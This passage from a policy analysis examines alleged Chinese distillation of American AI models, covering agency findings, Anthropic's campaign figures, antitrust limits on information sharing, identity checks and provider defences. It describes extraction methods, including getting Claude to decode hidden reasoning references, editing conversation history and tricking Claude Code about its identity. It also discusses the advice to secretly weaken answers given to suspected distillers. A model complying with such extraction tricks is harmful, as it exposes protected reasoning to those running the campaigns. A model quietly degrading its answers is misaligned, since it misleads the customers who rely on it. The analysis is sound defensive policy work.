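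| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several Claude and Gemini models | Improving M2's reasoning and programming |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five versions of GPT-5 | Improving Step 4's programming and use of tools |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Building its own models |

The agencies described an elaborate operation in which the companies sent requests through the American developers' own APIs, through cloud providers and through aggregators, which pass requests on to many models and hide the user's details. The companies also used resellers known in China as "transfer stations". Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which saved money. When an American company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies also tested the quality of the answers to find out whether someone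 was deliberately making them worse.

Some of the alleged conduct is not distillation. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software, and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Anthropic's terms may well forbid this, but writing software with Claude is different from training a model on its answers.

The agencies' list for DeepSeek does not fit the dates and reveals little about what went into R1. V3 and R1 were both out by January 2025, before most of the twelve models existed. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, for example, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant the updates. That would still not explain GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the agencies said the activity ended in mid-2025, before either was released. The list also leaves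 out o1, the OpenAI reasoning model at the centre of the original suspicions about R1. DeepSeek could have distilled GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time.

Moonshot's list also has oddities. It includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so Moonshot needed no disguised account to use it. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although they are the same Google model, perhaps because the agencies took the names from a menu or log in Moonshot's own software. The agencies also describe an internal platform that switches between providers. An American developer sees only the traffic that reaches its own service, so these descriptions suggest that the government either had a source inside Moonshot's systems or had combined several companies' records. This is speculation, as the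 agencies did not say where the lists came from.

They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. The only footnote in the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot is for this figure. It cites the "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", which had already stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

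In the rest of the advisory, according to ExecutiveGov, the agencies listed signs that a model's owner can use to recognise distillation, described the distillers' tactics and recommended defences. These signs may help a company catch the next campaign, but readers cannot use them to check who ran the earlier ones.

### What Beijing knew

The agencies stated most of their findings as fact, but said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. American intelligence agencies normally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, so if the agencies followed that convention, they saw a 20 to 45 per cent chance that Beijing did not know. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing, which is a stronger claim than awareness.

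Chinese authorities knew about the resellers. In June, they warned that relay services for foreign models could leak data or contain backdoors, and that some operators substituted cheaper models for the ones customers had paid for, as The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reported. The published warning is weak evidence that officials knew what DeepSeek or Alibaba was doing with Claude's answers, because it concerned the risks to Chinese users, and programmers use these services for ordinary work.

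Some of Anthropic's findings make it harder to believe that Chinese officials approved of at least one distillation method. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single target from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. DeepSeek forwarded work on a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. The Chinese government would presumably have stopped the forwarding if it had known about it, but it could still have known about distillation in general.

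### The quantities

Anthropic gave far more precise figures than the agencies, and they are much larger than those it published in February:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
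| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

These campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times February's total. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. Its software added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Alibaba turned the results into training data for Qwen. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to specific companies with "high confidence", but again published no account records.

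The figure for DeepSeek is the most surprising. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek generated about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had counted in February. If the July exchanges averaged as many tokens as Lambert estimated for the February campaigns, they would contain 110 to 300 billion tokens, at least 17 times as much text as Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. DeepSeek probably got less useful training data than that, since some of the exchanges were customers' requests and it may not have kept them all. Even so, small numbers are no longer a good reason to dismiss the complaint about DeepSeek.

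Anthropic also explained how Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained reasoning that it had tried to hide. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning, and the customer's software can send that reference back so that Claude can continue its earlier reasoning. The two companies saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

Anthropic and the agencies accused slightly different groups of companies. Anthropic included Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies left out, but not StepFun, which the agencies included. The agencies seem to have had sources besides Anthropic, perhaps OpenAI or Google. Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, so the two accounts may rest on the same records where they agree.

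### The advisory and the February memo

The agencies supported OpenAI's general complaint and greatly extended it, but on DeepSeek they wrote mostly about a different period.

| Point | February memo | September advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Companies named | DeepSeek | Six, including DeepSeek |
| Models targeted | OpenAI's, and American models in general | Listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
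| Quantity | No total in press accounts | Billions of tokens, millions of exchanges |
| Method of access | Resellers, disguised routing, automated collection | The same, plus cloud providers, shared subscriptions and automatic switching |
| DeepSeek's purpose | Training the successor to R1 | Training V3 and R1 |
| Basis for the attribution | Accounts that OpenAI tied to DeepSeek employees | No source given |
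| Chinese government | No reported claim that it knew | "Likely" aware |
| Response sought | Industry norms and best practices | Detection, altered answers and shared intelligence |

The agencies' passage on DeepSeek discussed V3 and R1, both more than a year old by February, and did not mention the successor that OpenAI had warned about. OpenAI's main inference remains unconfirmed. Anthropic's evidence from July gives it some support, since it suggests that DeepSeek was still collecting American models' reasoning in 2026, but the exchanges it describes came too late for any model that DeepSeek released around the Lunar New Year.

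The two documents agree most closely on methods. That is some corroboration, unless OpenAI was one of the agencies' sources, which seems quite possible.

The agencies' conclusions also went further than OpenAI's. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of free-riding, while the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how all six companies develop models.

### Replies from China

The Chinese companies have mostly not replied. Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment in July, and Xian's post was one employee's joke about dates. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose article ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In September 2025, DeepSeek had denied that R1's success depended on rivals' outputs, which contradicts the agencies' account of how the company trained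 R1. Neither side has published anything that would settle the dispute.

Beijing rejected the July accusation and insisted that China's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The day after the advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and likewise attributed China's progress to self-reliance. But she said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026), and her general denial did not address the accounts or the resellers. Trump and Xi were due to meet later that month and expected to discuss AI, so neither government had much reason to argue over details in public.

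The more substantive objections came from AI specialists. According to Shen, several replied to Kratsios on X, calling his accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointing out that copyright does not cover a model's output. The copyright point is a good answer to Helberg, who had spoken of stolen intellectual property, but it does not excuse the false identities and stolen payment cards that Anthropic says resellers use.

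### How much distillation explains

The agencies' strongest claim is that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the distillation indicate that it is the core of these companies' development work. Piyush Sharma, who runs an AI security company, reasoned similarly about Anthropic's earlier figure of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba, telling Johnson that "the goal was clearly replication". These numbers are good evidence of the companies' intent but much weaker evidence of how much they gained, because a developer might collect an enormous amount of text and find most of it useless.

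Lambert bases his case on how developers build models. In his account, distillation matters most in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples of good answers. The student model learns how to approach problems from the teacher's written-out reasoning, and sometimes picks up the teacher's name too, which is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. The developer still has to generate and filter more examples, then train the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training software reinforces the attempts that score well. Lambert says there is "A TON of work" between the first examples and a model like K3. He thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

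The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that Chinese companies were also distilling during reinforcement learning, and that this was making distillation more important. Lambert replied that using a model as expensive as Fable to grade millions of attempts would cost too much and would not help enough, since such grading is unreliable. He added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that researchers working on open models have had trouble getting good results from the most advanced models.

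Anthropic's September report supports parts of Lambert's account and casts doubt on others. Lambert considers fine-tuning data hard to use without the teacher model's actual reasoning, and Anthropic found that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu went to great lengths to get that reasoning. But he estimates that a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts, and Alibaba was sending almost three times that many in a day. He also said that using Claude in reinforcement learning involved very few samples, while in Anthropic's later cases Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude to judge answers and Xiaomi prepared data for reinforcement learning. Some of the excess probably comes from AI agents, which may make dozens of requests to complete one programming task. I doubt that explains all of it, and the companies may have found more uses for Claude's outputs than Lambert allows.

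Lambert also has an interest here because he builds open models. He warned in Interconnects that a crackdown on distillation could deprive American academics and small companies of the Chinese models they rely on. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he called synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, "arguably the single most useful method" in an AI researcher's daily work. A competitor's model is only one possible source of such data, but its usefulness explains why companies would take risks to get more of it.

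Ryan Fedasiuk's sympathies differ from Lambert's, since he wants the government to be ready to sanction Chinese developers for fraud, but he reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot independently developed its "agent swarm", in which many copies of a model work on a task together. He expects an end to adversarial distillation to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. His agreement with Lambert is not fully independent, because he cites Lambert's essay on what distillation contributes.

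The disagreement is partly about wording, because a company could make distillation the centre of its strategy, as the agencies say, and still depend on its own engineers for most of the result. It could also use Claude to do the engineering. Anthropic found Alibaba using Claude to build environments for reinforcement learning and to research model architecture, and SenseTime using it to write a distillation pipeline and run training. That help came from an American model, but none of it was distillation, so an estimate of the value of the copied answers would not include it.

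The public evidence fits Lambert's and Fedasiuk's view better than the agencies'. A student model needs a strong base, and no one has shown that the named companies got theirs from American models. But Anthropic's latest figures make distillation look considerably more valuable than it did in February, if only because companies rarely put this much effort into something that barely helps.

A controlled comparison would help most in judging how much access to Claude matters. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation using fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it did not say how large the gain was. It could publish the starting model, the number of exchanges, and the scores before and after. Researchers could also fine-tune one open base model on Claude's reasoning and an identical copy on reasoning from a freely available model. If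 the two performed about equally well, access to Claude would matter much less than the agencies think.

For K3, the government could release the number and dates of Moonshot's exchanges with Fable, which would show whether they came early enough to affect the model. If Bessent's watermarks are real, the government could let independent researchers repeat the test.

Another test may become possible as American developers get better at hiding their models' reasoning. If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, the companies that lose access should fall further behind, especially in the skills they were copying, such as programming. ByteDance, which neither the agencies nor Anthropic accused, might serve as a comparison, although it may just not have been caught. Changes in chip supply would make the results harder to interpret.

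In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, expects the loss of distillation to be "a temporary setback for some labs" and to hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Alibaba doesn't fit this argument well, because it is a large technology company and ran the biggest campaign Anthropic has measured. Xu has also suggested that Chinese companies will never learn to take the lead while they rely on distillation. Bessent said something close to this in Dallas on the day of the advisory: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If they are right, cutting off access would widen the American lead at first but might narrow it later, so a gap that grew for a year would not prove the agencies' case.

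## Sharing information about distillation attempts

Someone has to detect a distiller before its access can be cut off. In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI concluded that Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests over several developers, cloud providers and resellers so that no single one would detect them. The agencies urged American companies to compare their observations. Of the measures Washington has considered, this kind of cooperation is closest to OpenAI's February request for norms and best practices on defence. The companies already share some information, but they worry that antitrust law forbids them to do much more.

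### What one company can see

A Chinese developer that wanted a million worked programming problems might get a third each from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, using several resellers for each model. Each American company would then see roughly as much traffic as a few busy software companies generate.

The other businesses involved also see only part of the campaign. A cloud provider knows who pays the bill but may not look at the prompts. An aggregator knows which customer sent each request but may remove that detail before forwarding the request, so the model's developer can read the prompt without knowing who sent it. Combining these records would make the campaign much easier to recognise. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a House subcommittee in June that the necessary information "is distributed amongst a wide array of industry actors", according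 to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

Companies also need warnings when another developer closes a group of accounts, because the same prompts may then come to them and look like business from new customers.

CNAS has suggested that companies share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Account indicators could include the email addresses or payment details behind a group of accounts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without revealing it. But changing a single word normally produces a completely different hash, so a distiller can defeat a simple comparison by varying its prompts. Descriptions of the distillers' methods probably stay useful for longer than lists of accounts, because resellers replace accounts almost immediately.

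### The existing channels

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Meserole (2026) said in *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to the same subcommittee, that all six members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that three members had begun using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Some sharing probably happened earlier, because Anthropic's February attributions relied partly on what other companies had seen.

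Bloomberg's headline overstates how close the cooperation was. Two months later, in remarks that Just Security quotes, Meserole said the members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law to even have a conversation" about identifying distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Many of the companies that would need to take part are also not members of the Forum. It includes no start-ups, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, although the agencies listed Grok among the distillers' targets.

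Companies can also report to the government. According to Meserole, many leading developers have voluntary arrangements with federal bodies, including NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. H.R. 8283 would add a confidential reporting channel at the Commerce Department. Meserole wanted policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, and to clarify when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies volunteer. His concern about disclosure is reasonable, since a company might hesitate to describe a weakness in its defences if a competitor could later request the document.

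Kratsios promised in NSTM-4 that the government would tell companies about distillers and their tactics. The September advisory partly fulfilled that promise four and a half months later. A public advisory can describe tactics, but it is a poor way to circulate the addresses and accounts a distiller is currently using, because the distiller can read it too. The agencies would have to send those details privately. They may be doing so, but there is no public evidence of a regular service.

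Companies' public disclosures have the same timing problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI traced back to the first week of July. Anthropic caught DeepSeek extracting Claude's hidden reasoning that same month. If either company had warned the other at the time, the other could have searched its records for similar activity. They may have warned each other privately, but a public report at the end of September was too late to interrupt a campaign from July.

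### The antitrust worry

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal "per se", regardless of any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

In its May article on NSTM-4, Just Security concluded that narrow sharing about distillation would probably survive rule-of-reason review. This seems right, because a list of fraudulent accounts contains nothing about prices, costs or future products. Sharing it would hardly help OpenAI and Google overcharge their customers, but it would help both protect their services. However, the rule of reason depends on the facts of each case, so a cautious company lawyer will want to review each exchange of information, and the resellers can replace their accounts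 during that review.

It is legally riskier for companies to agree on a response to a distiller than to identify one. If the three companies agreed to refuse business from Alibaba, a competitor, it could look like a group boycott. This may be why the Forum's members have talked about detection but not countermeasures.

Agreeing to hold back a model is riskier still. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, which also made the model harder to distil. This protection does not last long if another company sells a comparable model to everyone, because distillers can use that one, so several developers would have to restrict their models together. But an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell resembles a restraint on output, which courts may condemn per se. Just Security warns that public safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason.

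Companies can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for a formal opinion in advance, but getting one often takes months. The two agencies also added uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000.

It is hard to judge how much antitrust law explains the lack of cooperation. The companies had complained about it for years before the February memo, and Meserole's testimony is fairly specific. But most of the evidence comes from the companies and from people who want the law changed. Both Just Security articles come from the Law Reform Institute, which drafted legislation on the subject in 2025, and neither describes a lawsuit against companies for sharing security information. Companies also have other reasons to keep quiet, such as not wanting competitors to know how much a distiller took from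 them. An exemption would not remove those reasons, though it would make legal risk a less convincing excuse.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies had the same worry about sharing information on hackers. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC jointly said they did not believe antitrust "is – or should be – a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their statement could not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, so Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes.

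Just Security recommends that the government repeat both steps for distillation. The 2015 Act does not solve the problem, because Congress wrote it for conventional cybersecurity threats. A lawyer could reasonably doubt whether a suspicious pattern of programming questions counts as one.

The agencies had not taken the first step by late July, when Just Security reported that they had issued no guidance on AI security. They had asked for public comments on replacing the 2000 guidelines, and RAND and several other research groups urged them to cover AI security in the new version.

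Congress has not passed a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act either. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). A long-term renewal is stalled because Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech, an issue unrelated to AI (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

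If the Act lapsed, companies would lose little protection for sharing information about distillation, because the Act gives them little now. But they would lose protection for reporting related crimes such as account hacking, and supporters of a new exemption would have to build it on a law that Congress had allowed to expire.

### The July bill

The second step is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July with Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about listed AI security risks. These include distillation, help with biological weapons, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*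 (2026), from Schiff's office, says the exemption would cover sharing through the Frontier Model Forum and federal bodies.

The bill would also allow competitors to delay or limit releases together if they notified the Justice Department first. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. It would need internal controls on how its staff used the information, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law.

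Two of the conditions could make the exemption less useful. The bill covers theft, including distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran when it poses a significant threat to national security. Distillers from other countries would fall outside the exemption, and a company often does not know who is behind an account when it first becomes suspicious. The company must also act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Stopping a distiller also protects the developer's revenue, so a plaintiff might argue that the company's purpose was mixed. A court might well reject that argument, but the bill is meant to spare companies this uncertainty.

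Letting developers agree to delay releases is harder to justify than letting them share information, because a few large developers could benefit from keeping a powerful model off the market, whatever their reason for agreeing to do so. Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely because of the safeguards, but the Law Reform Institute advised the bill's sponsors. Google is the only member of the Forum on Schiff's list of endorsers.

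### Privacy

Antitrust concerns have received far more attention than privacy concerns in this debate. IAPS noted in its follow-up memo that H.R. 8283 does not address the antitrust or data privacy barriers to cooperation, and asked that any solution preserve "appropriate data privacy".

Sharing information puts ordinary users at risk because prompts can contain medical questions, unpublished work or a company's source code. Resellers also serve ordinary customers, so a shared list of suspicious accounts would probably include people who only wanted to use Claude. Hashing their email addresses does not fully protect them, because anyone who can guess an address can hash it and look for a match. The risk is greater if the information also goes to the FBI or the NSA, which might be interested in these users for other reasons.

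Companies could reduce these risks by sharing technical patterns before personal details, and by deleting records of activity that turns out to be legitimate. The 2015 Act requires companies to remove personal information not directly related to a threat before sharing data. A similar rule would suit distillation, although companies would need to do some work to determine which of a reseller's customers are related to the threat.

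### The agencies' defensive advice

Besides information sharing, the agencies recommended that companies improve detection and alter the answers they give suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies advised companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that reach their limits immediately instead of building up gradually. Other signs include groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands or millions of queries on one topic.

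None of these signs proves distillation. A company deciding which model to buy would switch between models often, and a large customer might reach its limit on the first day. The signs are more useful in combination, which is another reason to compare records across providers.

The advice on altering answers is more unusual. A developer could give a suspected distiller less detailed reasoning, different but still correct reasoning, or answers in a varied style. A student model trained on these answers would learn less. The agencies advised developers not to tell the suspect, because a distiller who knew about the change would move to another account. But they wanted developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, because a secretly weakened model would spoil their results.

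When a developer closes a distiller's account, the distiller knows it needs to open another. If the developer alters its answers instead, the distiller wastes money on them until it notices. But the agencies also reported that the Chinese companies test answers for this kind of interference. Altering answers also does more harm than closing an account when the developer mistakes an honest customer for a distiller. The customer can complain about a closed account, but may never find out that worse answers are the reason its software stopped working properly.

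A developer can do a good deal to limit distillation without its competitors' help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. If the reduction lasts, it is much larger than any effect attributed to information sharing. Still, Anthropic can only measure the distillation it detects, and it would need its competitors' records to find out whether distillers who gave up on Claude may have moved to GPT or Gemini.

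The agencies did not propose a way to exchange such records. SecureWorld points out that they did not name an organiser or explain what legal protection participants would have.

### The NIST guidance bill

A second bipartisan bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would put NIST in charge of federal guidance on distillation attacks. Johnson (2026) disclosed the bill on 22 October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, before its sponsors released it. Its sponsors are Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican who also cosponsors the July bill.

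NIST would write voluntary standards and best practices for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill defines these entities as people or organisations with headquarters in one of the four countries, or acting under the direction of a company based there. NIST's director could designate others. The agency would also convene an "AI Cybersecurity Roundtable" of government and industry representatives to develop voluntary standards for a separate problem, using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

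NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange of ideas and data among open-model developers. This may be the most useful part of the bill, since NSTM-4 has no test for telling the two apart.

Large developers would probably learn little from the resulting guidance, since NIST would have to get much of it from them, but smaller ones could benefit more. In March, IAPS proposed a similar NIST framework mainly for small model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which often lack the expertise to build their own defences. Harrigan and Whitesides chose voluntary standards instead of the minimum standards IAPS wanted. Voluntary guidance might prompt a respectable cloud company to act if it had not thought about distillation, but it would not deter the resellers, who earn more when distillers send more requests.

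According to Johnson, the bill was still a new proposal that no committee had voted on. H.R. 8283 would also require the Commerce Department to publish best practices, but the administration could ask NIST to start writing them without waiting for either bill to pass.

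## Identity checks on the customers of AI APIs

When an American developer closes a distiller's account, the distiller can usually get another under a different name. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a business to verify who its customers are, could make this harder. Banks have followed such rules for decades, but no federal rule yet requires companies that sell access to AI models to do the same, so the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic carry out are voluntary.

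### What banks do

According to Moody's *KYC in context*, most countries base their know-your-customer rules for banks on Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. A bank first identifies the customer and verifies their identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must also find its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, because a criminal can easily open an account in the name of a shell company. The bank then monitors the account for transactions that don't fit what it knows about the customer, and examines high-risk customers more closely. In many countries, it must also report suspicious transactions to the authorities.

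BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes two ways to adapt these duties to AI. Cloud companies could check the developers who rent their chips to train models, or AI companies could check the people who use finished models. A distiller collecting answers from Claude is a user, so only the second kind would apply to it at that stage. Most policy work has focused on the first kind.

The bank's duties would apply fairly directly to a developer that sells its own API. OpenAI, for example, would verify the person who opens an account and the company behind it, find out who owns the company, and compare the company's requests with its stated business. A travel agency that asked for 10,000 worked programming problems would stand out. The reporting duty is harder to adapt because no law defines a suspicious prompt or specifies which agency should receive reports.

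Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell other developers' models through their cloud platforms. The cloud company has the customer's contract and payment details, so it would have to verify the customer's identity. The model's developer would need a way to ask the cloud company who sent a suspicious request.

A routing service often sends its users' requests through its own account with each developer, so the developer may see thousands of users as one customer. Banks have a similar problem when they handle payments for another bank's customers, and they deal with it partly by examining how well the other bank checks them. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule for AI could require routing services to verify their users and let developers inspect the results. If the rule didn't cover these services, distillers could avoid it by using one.

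### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

The closest Washington has come to such a rule is a January 2024 Commerce Department proposal for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace it to an order President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks in the SolarWinds attack. Trump told Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Industry objections stalled the work early in the Biden administration, which later revived it and added the aim of finding out who was training powerful AI models on American cloud services. Chinese companies could use those services to rent chips that export controls stopped them from buying.

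The proposal would require cloud companies to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and internet addresses, and to try to identify the beneficial owners. It also covers resellers of cloud services. If a foreign customer wanted to train a large AI model, the company would have to report how much computing power the training would use, when it would start and finish, and how well the customer protected its systems. Commerce could then use "special measures" to make the company close the account or refuse to open one.

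The proposal probably does not cover ordinary API access. The 2021 order defines the services it covers as computing resources on which customers can run software of their own choice, whereas a customer who sends prompts to Claude is using software that Anthropic chose. The training reports also would not reveal the collection of a teacher model's answers. They might reveal the later training of a student model if a Chinese company did it on an American cloud platform, but not if it used its own data centre. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* suggests that the rule "could push KYC obligations" onto model APIs, but VOVE ID sells identity checks and has an interest in that reading.

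Commerce took comments on its proposed rule until 29 April 2024 and aimed to finish it by the end of that year, but it does not appear to have issued a final version. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still complete the identification rules. To extend them to APIs, it would need a broader definition of the services covered and perhaps new legal authority.

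Even a finished rule might have had limited effect. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told GZERO Media that China would find a way around it in "a few years."

### Proposals for APIs

Hardly anyone has since proposed a full KYC duty for companies that sell API access. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 proposal often mentioned in this debate, covers companies that supply computing power. IAPS came closer in March 2026 by including "access controls" in its proposed NIST framework, but did not specify which documents companies should ask for or how far they should investigate a customer's owners.

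In Congress, the debate over H.R. 8283 has focused more on punishing distillers and account sellers than on making developers verify their customers. Anthropic has argued for verification in one area, writing in its September report on misuse that safe access to advanced biological knowledge "will necessarily require account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy". It was describing how AI companies should handle dangerous subjects, and did not ask for a legal duty to check everyone.

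### What the companies check

Anthropic's restrictions on Chinese customers already include something like a beneficial ownership rule. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional ban to businesses elsewhere if more than half of their ownership is in unsupported countries. Some Russian media reported this as a new restriction in November 2026, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that it dated from the previous year. The confusion probably arose because the revised policy announced in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) took effect on 12 November.

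The ownership limit applies to Claude's website, its API and access through cloud platforms, according to *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant. Including cloud platforms matters because the resellers Anthropic described in February had spread their accounts across those platforms too.

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026. Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the user must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie for Persona, the outside company that runs the check. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Banks, by contrast, identify every customer at the start. Checking only suspicious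 accounts spares most users the trouble, but a distiller who avoids suspicion may never have to show ID.

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for API customers who wanted its most advanced models. Someone at the organisation had to show a government ID, which could verify only one organisation every 90 days. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI also planned to screen outside services that give users direct access to its models, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported. The screening covers at least some routing services, so OpenAI is starting to do voluntarily what a KYC rule might require.

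The changes that Anthropic described in October 2026 rely much less on identity. They protect Claude's written-out reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three kinds of defence:

- **Limits on new accounts.** API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with Anthropic's newest models, which distillers had done to expose hidden reasoning.
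- **Automatic blocking.** Classifiers (programs that sort requests) recognise attempts to extract reasoning and block them. Anthropic says they wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand.
- **Higher costs.** Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests.

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. It reported a reduction of 90 to 99 per cent in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). That figure covers only reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting plenty of ordinary answers.

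An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of how well hiding a model's reasoning protects against distillation. A model distilled from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, while one distilled from summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the reasoning evidently helps, but the second model still did quite well. The reported results omit the model's score before distillation, so it is impossible to tell how much either version gained.

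### Exchanges per account

A provider cannot find a large campaign just by looking for busy accounts. The roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges each. The average account in these campaigns would never have triggered a review for accounts making more than 1,000 exchanges in a day.

The September report allows the same calculation for shorter periods:

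| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Customer requests forwarded by Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

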